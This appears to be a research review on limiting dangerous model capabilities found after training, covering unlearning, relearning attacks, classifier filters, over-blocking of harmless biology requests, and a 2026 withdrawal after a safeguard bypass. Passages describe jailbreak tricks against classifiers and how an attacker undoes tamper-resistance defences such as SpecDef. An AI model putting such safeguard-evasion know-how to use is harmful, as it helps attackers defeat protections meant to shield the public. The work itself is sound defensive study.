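Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learned in training. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe a model that has never seen anything about tigers but knows about cats, stripes and size, which it needs for other animals. If a user defines a tiger in the prompt as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. They argue that a model with enough general chemistry could similarly work out a forbidden recipe from a description of the product. In their view, no removal method is sufficient, because none can do better than never training on the material, so a developer also has to filter the model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same problem with search tools, which can fetch whatever the training text left out.

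O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to test whether models trained on filtered data could use information supplied in the prompt. The models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

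The same objection came up in the LessWrong discussion of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presenting GRAM. The reply was that filtering still helps because it makes misuse more expensive and easier to detect. Someone who wants to restore the model's knowledge of virology through the prompt may have to supply millions of tokens and pay for the model to process them, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can check that text and intervene. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length about the task, which gives a classifier more text to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could usually find it without the model.

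These replies are convincing when the missing knowledge consists of facts and the model stays on the company's servers. They are weaker for a model with public weights, because nobody can monitor what its users put in the prompt. They also assume that the missing knowledge takes a lot of text to supply, but a short description of one new technique might be enough for a model that can work out the rest. Finally, they assume that the model's reasoning is visible, and a model that reasons without writing out its steps gives a classifier less to check.

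O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company could keep dual-use knowledge in a database outside the model and let the model search it only in trusted users' sessions. For toxicology, this would give drug developers the data they need without a second model. The public model would still need a core without toxicology knowledge.

### Toxicology and code-breaking

Retraining suits the toxicology example well. The developer can take the names of harmful substances from existing databases, search the training text for passages that mention them, and use a classifier to separate the dangerous passages from ordinary medicine. The developer can then delete the dangerous passages or route them to a new module, which would keep the knowledge available for drug safety work. The model would retain some ability by generalizing from similar compounds, and it would perform slightly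 worse on neighbouring subjects. But the evidence on biology and medicine suggests that the new model would be much less useful to a poisoner, and that restoring the knowledge would take substantial effort.

For code-breaking, the developer would not know what to leave out of the training text. It could remove published attacks, but not new ones like the attack on SpoC. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small part of the training text teaches them. Skill at code-breaking probably comes from a very large part of the text, including proofs, textbooks and working programs.

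Rathi and Radford's classifier looks only for text on the dangerous subject, but they also describe a more ambitious filter that would remove whatever text most improves the dangerous ability, regardless of its subject. Methods for tracing an ability back to its training data exist, but they require a lot of computation, and for code-breaking they might pick out the best mathematics and programming text in the collection. A model trained without that text would be worse at code-breaking because it would be worse at mathematics and programming in general.

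If the developer keeps the mathematics and code, a new run will probably produce the same skill again. The skill may even be stronger, since companies rarely pay for a new run without also trying to improve the model. Removing the literature on attacks would at least make the model rediscover known methods or look them up, which could slow down an unskilled user, but that is a small benefit for a complete training run.

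## Unlearning the ability in the finished model

Unlearning takes far less compute than a new training run. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology in 250 training steps of four examples each. A developer could do that within days of finding a dangerous ability. The effectiveness of unlearning depends on how much of the ability it removes from the weights.

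Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + γ · L_retain(θ),

where γ sets the weight of the second term. The retain term is usually either the ordinary prediction loss or a measure of how far the model's internal activity on the retain set has drifted from the original. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

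### What the methods optimise

Gradient ascent, the crude method that flips the sign of the training loss, minimises the log-probability of the forget set. Log-probability has no lower limit, so the updates continue even after the model has stopped producing the passages in that set, and they can severely damage the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake by comparing the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the copy gives to it. The loss that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for NPO then simplifies to

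L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

averaged over the forget set, where β is a constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and a passage has 20 tokens. Once each token has become ten times less likely, r is 10⁻²⁰ and w is about 0.02, so almost no pressure remains on that passage.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from 2024, acts inside the network. At a chosen layer the model represents each token t as a long list of numbers, h(t). RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c, and minimises

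L_RMU = Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

on the forget set. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question was. The retain term keeps the representations of other text close to their original values.

MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues used as their example of unlearning, maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so a perfectly treated model would answer a toxicology question by guessing at random.

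These objectives concern what the model does when it processes text like the forget set, and none includes a term that measures whether the facts are still in the weights.

### Adding a module after training

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tried something closer to a module. Their problem was an image classifier that had trained on some bad examples, of which the developer had found only a part. REM has four steps:

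1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Apply NPO to the original weights until the network no longer reproduces the known bad examples.
3. Fine-tune on all the training data to repair the damage. Every known bad example passes through the same subset of the new neurons, while each other example gets its own random subset. NPO continues on the original weights.
4. Delete the new neurons.

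The repair step inevitably reintroduces the bad examples that nobody has found. But by then the shared subset is the easiest place to learn such errors, so much of the relearning happens there and is removed when the subset is deleted. This resembles absorption, except that the developer creates the module afterwards.

The researchers corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping two classes, or adding a visual trigger tied to one class. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the bad examples to each method. On average, the REM-treated classifier correctly labeled 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 65% for NPO alone. A classifier retrained from scratch without the known bad examples correctly labeled 54%, because it learned the same errors again from the undiscovered ones.

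That last figure is a bad sign for the toxicology example, since nobody will find every relevant paper. REM is also attractive for access control, because a developer could keep the new neurons and switch them on for vetted users. But the experiments used small image classifiers and aimed to correct mistakes, whereas toxicology is accurate knowledge tied to the rest of medicine. The experiments also measured success by accuracy on corrupted and clean images, which does not show how quickly fine-tuning would bring the errors back. Since REM cleans the original weights with NPO, it could well have NPO's weakness on this point.

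### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues proposed another route in 2025: unlearn first, then distil. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to match the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). For each piece of text, training minimises the difference between the two distributions over the next token:

L = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)).

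The teacher here is the unlearned model, and the student starts without the dangerous knowledge. The student learns only from the teacher's predictions, so it doesn't pick up what the teacher still holds in its weights but no longer expresses. In principle, the student therefore lacks the dangerous knowledge instead of merely suppressing it.

It also saves much less compute than unlearning alone, because teaching a fresh model everything else takes a substantial training run. The first step has to work well, because if the teacher's predictions on medical text still reflect toxicology, the student will learn some toxicology from them. For code-breaking, the student would copy the teacher's mathematics and programming, as the developer wants, but could then rebuild the skill from them.

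### How quickly the knowledge comes back

In 2024, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on unlearned facts. Other researchers have since tested unlearned models alongside modular and filtered ones.

In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, training on biology undid RMU in 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. SGTM and the strict filter each took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. A weak filter, which dropped only the articles labelled as biology, took 325 steps, or 85 million tokens, so even an imperfect filter was much harder to undo than unlearning. Some of SGTM's early resistance may come from its being a slightly weaker model overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, its recovery eventually tracked that of the weakly filtered model.

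Roland and colleagues also ran their relearning test on MaxEnt, in the 800-million-parameter setting. The MaxEnt model scored low on the removed subjects before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject restored most of the lost performance, whereas GRAM's removal mostly held. MaxEnt is also awkward for access control because each capability profile needs its own unlearned copy of the model. This hardly matters for a single late discovery, since the developer needs only the original and one treated copy.

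### Tuning the attack

An attacker can choose a learning rate (the step size η) that the defender didn't test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defences at several learning rates. It counted the training steps until a model scored above 60% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Most of the defended models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives a selection of the results, including those for TAR, a method designed to resist tampering.

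| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at η = 10⁻⁶ | Steps at η = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 (reached 56%) | 40 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 (reached 51%) | 66 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 (reached 31%) | 126 | 66 |
| Strictly filtered model | 41% | no result | no result | 126 |

TAR appeared successful at the lowest learning rate, but at five times that rate it failed after 126 steps. None of the earlier unlearning methods withstood the full range of learning rates. At the highest rate, the attacker needed only 13 more steps against RMU than against a model with no defence.

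The filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues withstood the attack about twice as long as TAR and more than five times as long as RMU, though the comparison is rough because it started from a different base model. It failed much sooner than in their own test, where filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Perhaps the newer attack used text closer to the exam questions. Either way, the size of filtering's advantage depends on the attack.

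Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, did stop ordinary fine-tuning. It exploits a limit of gradient descent. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by (1 − ηc), so training diverges if ηc is greater than 2. SpecDef stretches a few directions inside selected weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that shrink them back. This makes the curvature much larger without changing the model's answers. With a factor of 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates tested.

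An informed attacker can undo this, most simply by multiplying each stretched matrix by the layer that compensates for it. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can spread a stretch of size M over k layers, so that each has a stretch of only M^(1/k), although the model grows in proportion to k. A factor of 10,000 spread over four layers is a factor of 10 in each, which ordinary training can handle. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, so Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods against accidental misuse and not against a determined adversary. SpecDef also slows harmless fine-tuning, which is another drawback for open models.

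### Newer methods and how hard their tests are

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the fast recovery. They looked at how a model's internal representations vary across the forget set and found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and relearning restores them first. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction is

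R ≈ 1 − exp(−aσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of steps and a is a constant. If an attack has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the forget loss, which pushes the changes into directions that recover slowly. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on some of the facts, as an attacker would, and tests it on the others. The original Llama model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The table shows the results for four treated versions.

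| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking, a method related to RMU, pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original direction. CIR, an earlier technique, filters common patterns out of the unlearning gradients. The full combination ended at 26.4% on biology after the attack, barely above guessing.

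This is a large improvement over NPO and RMU, but MCU accounts for only part of it. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the relearned cybersecurity score by less than one point. Replacing MCU with an older technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, gave an even lower cybersecurity score after relearning, 28.5%, although MCU did better on biology.

The test is strict in that the researchers report the attacker's best score over as many as 100 passes through the data. It is easier than Rosati and colleagues' test in other respects. The cybersecurity set has only 203 questions, with three short sentences written for each, and Xiao and colleagues describe no search over learning rates. Their own formula implies that a slow direction also recovers if the attacker trains for long enough. They argue that this would not happen in practice because the useful signal along such directions averages out,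 but a much larger attack would test this.

The tests did include one stronger attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model until its internal activity matches that of the original. After this attack, the full combination scored only 28.7% on cybersecurity. This is a useful stress test, but an attacker who already had the original model would have no reason to attack the unlearned one.

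Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, makes the loss on harmful text nearly flat around the released weights, so the first steps of fine-tuning have little effect. It also makes the curvature uneven, so no single learning rate suits every direction. They added BECON to NPO and attacked the resulting model with hazardous biology questions. With NPO alone, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the data, but it stayed at 26% when BECON was added. When the attacker had 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added.

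Sixty examples at one learning rate is a mild attack. The same paper shows what a stronger one might do in another experiment, where the researchers used BECON to protect a model's refusals. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same as in the biology test, the attacked model gave harmful answers to 1% of malicious prompts. This rose to 34% at five times that rate and 55% at a hundred times. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. A single run can also be misleading because results vary by chance. A rival method gave 10% harmful answers in one run and more than 40% in two others that differed only in their random seed.

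Neither newer method has therefore passed a test as demanding as the one that broke the earlier methods. They may still make attacks considerably harder. It would help to attack both, alongside a filtered model of the same size, using millions of tokens and a wide range of learning rates.

### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning can harm knowledge that the developer wants to keep, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose one step of gradient ascent raises the loss ℓ_f on a toxicology paper. The loss ℓ_m on a medical paper then changes by approximately

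Δℓ_m ≈ η ∇ℓ_m · ∇ℓ_f.

If the model uses the same features for both papers, their gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive, and unlearning also makes the model worse at medicine. The retain set is meant to counteract this.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, unlearning biology with RMU cut the model's score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, from 65.1% to 45.5%, and NPO cut it to 51.9%. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU left it at 64.5%, so severe general damage can now be avoided. In the experiment on refusals, BECON had little effect on MMLU but lowered scores on two tests of reasoning and common sense by about four points.

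MMLU averages scores over dozens of subjects, so it can hide the losses that matter most here. A model could become much worse at pharmacology while its history and law scores stayed the same, and its average would hardly change. A developer removing toxicology knowledge from a model would need separate tests for drug safety, emergency medicine and similar fields.

The choice of retain set makes this harder. Nguyen and colleagues used general encyclopaedia text, which does little to protect neighbouring subjects. Xiao and colleagues used biology text when they unlearned hazardous biology, which should protect neighbours better. But medical text is full of doses and side effects, so a medical retain set would teach the model some toxicology again. Schoepf and colleagues saw the same problem in their image classifiers, where methods that rely on the retain set brought back errors that nobody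 had found.

### Writing a forget set for a skill

For toxicology, the developer can build a forget set from the lists of harmful substances that a filter would use, but no such list exists for code-breaking.

A definition of memorisation that Schoepf and colleagues take from earlier research makes the difference precise. For a training example x, it compares

P(correct on x, if x was in the training data) − P(correct on x, if it was not).

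Leaving out a training example that gives the lethal dose of an obscure compound probably makes a large difference, because a model can hardly guess the number. No training example shows how to break a cipher that nobody has broken before, so there is none to leave out. A model that breaks the cipher does so using what it learned from other documents, and leaving out any one of them would make almost no difference.

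A forget set of published attacks would have the same gap as a filter that removes them, because the model could still derive new ones. The forget set could instead contain the model's own successful attempts at code-breaking. However, most of the tokens in those records are ordinary algebra and programming, so a method like NPO would make the model less likely to produce either. With a strong retain set of mathematics and code, the model might learn to fail only when a task looks like code-breaking. This would suppress the ability only superficially, since a user could present the same task as a puzzle about lattices.

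Measuring whether unlearning worked is no easier, because none of the relearning tests above covers long tasks with tools, such as searching for a flaw in a cipher.

### Where suppression may be enough

The relearning results matter most when outsiders can train the weights. If a model's weights are public, unlearning toxicology would deter a casual user but delay a competent attacker by perhaps a few hours. A developer who discovers the hazard before releasing the weights should not rely on unlearning.

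If the model stays on the company's servers, outsiders cannot run a relearning attack. They can only send prompts, so the unlearning is sufficient if no prompt brings the knowledge out. The company could serve the unlearned copy to the public and keep the original for vetted toxicologists. This seems a sensible use of unlearning for a knowledge hazard, especially while the company waits for its next training run. Xiao and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had recovered unlearned knowledge through adversarial prompts, so the company would still have to test the unlearned copy against such prompts.

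Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, but the company sets the learning rate and the number of steps, the two settings that did most to defeat BECON. Nguyen and colleagues tested this arrangement with 1,000 training examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. After this fine-tuning, a normally trained model gave harmful answers to 24% of malicious prompts, compared with 4% for a model protected by BECON. The experiment tested refusals rather than unlearned facts, but the results suggest that slowing an attacker down is more useful when the defender controls the training settings.

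The company also has to be careful with its own changes to the model. Xiao and colleagues mention that further fine-tuning can revive unlearned knowledge, and so can quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. The tests should therefore cover the exact version that customers will use. If somebody steals the weights, the unlearned copy offers about as much protection as it would after a public release, while the original kept for vetted users offers none.

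## Filtering, restricting access and withdrawing the model

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs and outputs at run time, limit who may use it, delay its release or withdraw it. These measures can work even if nobody foresaw the hazard before training, but someone must define the hazard before a filter can block it.

### Making a filter for a new category

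If the developer has just recognised toxicology as a hazard, it starts by writing a policy that separates acceptable requests from dangerous ones. The policy might allow questions about the maximum dose of a painkiller and forbid requests for help making a compound more poisonous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example from the company's rules: its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

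The developer then needs examples of text the filter should block and text it should allow. People can collect and label them by hand, or a language model can write them. Anthropic generates its examples from the written rules, which it calls a constitution. The developer fine-tunes a small language model on the examples to make a classifier that scores each text. The filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

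A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with a chatbot. After setting the threshold, the developer has to watch for errors in real use, and can start with a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real traffic without blocking anything.

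### Filters that read their policy

A conventional classifier infers a policy from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the classifiers in the company's Moderation API as an example. They are fast and cheap to run, but their list of hazards is fixed, and changing the policy means retraining them.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy and a text as input and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. To cover toxicology, the developer writes a new policy without changing any weights, so a first version could be running within a day or so. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or still changing, and when there are too few examples to train a good classifier. Both conditions are likely in the week after a late discovery.

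OpenAI reports that this flexible approach can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computation. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. To save computation, the company uses small classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects, and the reasoning model reviews only those. OpenAI often begins with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns about the real risks.

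A developer could also use the slow filter to build a fast one. Cunningham and colleagues used a larger classifier's scores to train one that needs very little compute, and it worked about as well as one trained on their usual labelled data.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. In a public contest, one person found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

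The main weakness was that each classifier checked only half of the conversation. An attacker could scatter a request among harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Such tricks also make the model less capable, some more than others. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers will find tricks that reduce performance less.

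Their successor replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer against it while the model is still writing. This made attacks harder to find but cost half as much again to run. The researchers recovered the cost in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. If ψₜ is the list of the model's internal activations at token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

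pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b),

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word does not condemn a whole answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the decision was based on a weighted average of both scores. The table compares the stages. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

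| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are beyond doubt, since the final system adds only about 1% to what a large model uses. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few high-risk attacks. If the final system were no better than the one in the top row, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems.

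Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody in the paid contest found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So it seems safer to assume that these filters make attacks take more effort than that they make them impossible.

### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

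An error rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests are rare too. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

f(1 − p) ÷ (t · p).

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, then in a million requests it stops an average of 9.5 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. That is about 53 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. At the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%, the ratio would be 400 to one. If only one request in a million were harmful, the ratio would be more than 500 to one even at the 0.05% rate.

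The last few harmful requests are the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches 99% of harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests it blocks rises to 1%. Out of a million requests, the filter now stops 0.4 more harmful ones and 9,500 more harmless ones. That is nearly 24,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one, which is far too many for most kinds of misuse but possibly reasonable for a biological weapon.

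### Over-blocking in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted such a trade when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its older filters had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company considered its 2025 models too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it designed their safeguards mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It could no longer say that its new models were too weak to help sophisticated users.

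One reason was that the new models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, though nobody had explicitly trained them to do so. Anthropic found that they did this better than specialised protein models, using general biological reasoning. A filter based on a list of known weapons would not detect someone applying this ability to a dangerous virus.

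Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology at first. When a classifier fired, the system sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Wrongly blocking a request does less harm when the user still gets an answer, so the developer can block more widely. Fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a fallback, but biologists were badly affected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

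In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

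The 85% figure is the reduction in how often the filter fires. Switching the filter off would have reduced that by 100%, so the number of dangerous requests the new version misses matters just as much. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. However, the original filter was blocking questions that no sensible policy would forbid, so much of the reduction probably did little to weaken safety.

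A later change to the cybersecurity filter shows how much the number of interventions depends on the policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of the company's coding tool, partly because the public model was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits.

### One model, several levels of access

Developers can apply different filters to different users. Along with Fable 5, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed. At first, only selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filter.

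These combinations are capability profiles. To add a category, the developer only has to build another filter. Access can also depend on a check on the user, as in Wybitul's scheme. By November 2026, organisations could apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The two versions have identical weights, so comparing them shows how much the filters reduce performance for a user. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Whenever the filters were triggered, an older model finished the task, which probably explains most of the gap.

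Vetting is slow and leaves people out. In September, only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1, and the biology programme had just enrolled its first participants. An approved user can also be dishonest or lose control of an account, and with the filters off, nothing in the model would stop misuse. This is one reason to monitor conversations afterwards, which can also reveal an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. At the June launch, Anthropic required customers to let it keep all traffic on these models for 30 days. It later said this policy had caused problems with customers, and in September it announced a system that would let companies keep the data in their own cloud storage.

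### The withdrawal in June 2026

Withdrawing a hosted model is the quickest response. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

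According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. The government's letter did not specify the security concern, so this explanation relies on Anthropic's account. The order was therefore prompted by the failure of a filter for a known hazard rather than the discovery of a new ability.

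Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's later tests support the first point, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration. However, the company was testing its own product, and the government may have had concerns that it did not put in the letter.

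The repair took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Government researchers tested the classifier. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

The order of these steps was unusual. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, had urged AI developers to borrow from incident response in cybersecurity, where a company plans ahead, detects and analyses a problem, contains it, and then recovers and reviews what happened. In June, containment came first, and most of the analysis followed while the models were offline. Containing first is sensible when the danger could be extreme and nobody yet knows whether it is. In this case it caused a lot of disruption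 over a finding that turned out to be minor, at least by Anthropic's account.

Anthropic has since proposed a faster way to do the analysis. The method scores a jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4. For the most severe class, the company would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

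If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools would, its level is 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same output adds nothing today because every scanner detects it. The scale covers only jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but the comparison with existing tools would be just as useful for deciding how to respond to a newly discovered ability.

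### The delay in November 2026

A delay disrupts users less than a withdrawal, because nobody loses a tool they already depend on. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It gave its researchers six more weeks to improve them, and Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with development.

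The company also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Such limits matter when a dangerous capability is discovered after training, because a filter on the public service doesn't restrict staff who work with the unfiltered model.

Six weeks is long enough to rewrite a policy and retrain a classifier, judging by the biology update, but a new training run for a large model would probably take longer. The delay therefore gives the company time to improve its filters, but the model will still have the abilities that worry the company when it is released.

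### The ability stays in the weights

All the measures in this section are easy to undo. The developer can move a threshold, restore an older policy or reopen access, and the model is as useful as before. Unlearning and retraining can be undone only if the developer keeps the old weights. Because a filter is easy to loosen, it is reasonable to start with one that is far too broad and narrow it later, as Anthropic did with biology.

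These measures are easy to undo because they leave the ability in the weights, so anyone who gets past the filter has the full ability. Once the weights are public, the measures hardly work, because nobody has to install a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that hosts the open model can still filter its own service, but that only protects against careless users. *Deployment Corrections* excluded openly released models for this reason and advised developers of the most capable models to keep control over access.

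### Toxicology and code-breaking behind a filter

For toxicology, the developer could deploy a policy-reading filter almost at once, then generate examples from existing lists of harmful substances and train a faster classifier. The difficult part would be separating harmful requests from medical questions. People often ask about overdoses, side effects and household poisons, and a parent whose child has swallowed something needs an answer quickly. The filter should let such questions through and block requests to design or improve a poison. Drug developers need help with requests that are much more similar to the prohibited ones, so they would have to go through a verification programme.

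The fallback needs more thought here than it did for Fable 5. An older model was probably trained on the same toxicology papers, so sending it the blocked requests may give little protection. A copy of the current model with the dangerous knowledge unlearned would be a better choice, and its weaker knowledge of neighbouring subjects would affect only the requests the filter caught.

For code-breaking, an older model is a better fallback, because the skill has grown so quickly that last year's model may lack it. A filter also has an advantage over methods that change the model, because it can take the purpose of a conversation into account. The model can keep doing algebra for everyone while the filter stops a session in which the user is plainly trying to recover somebody's secret key.

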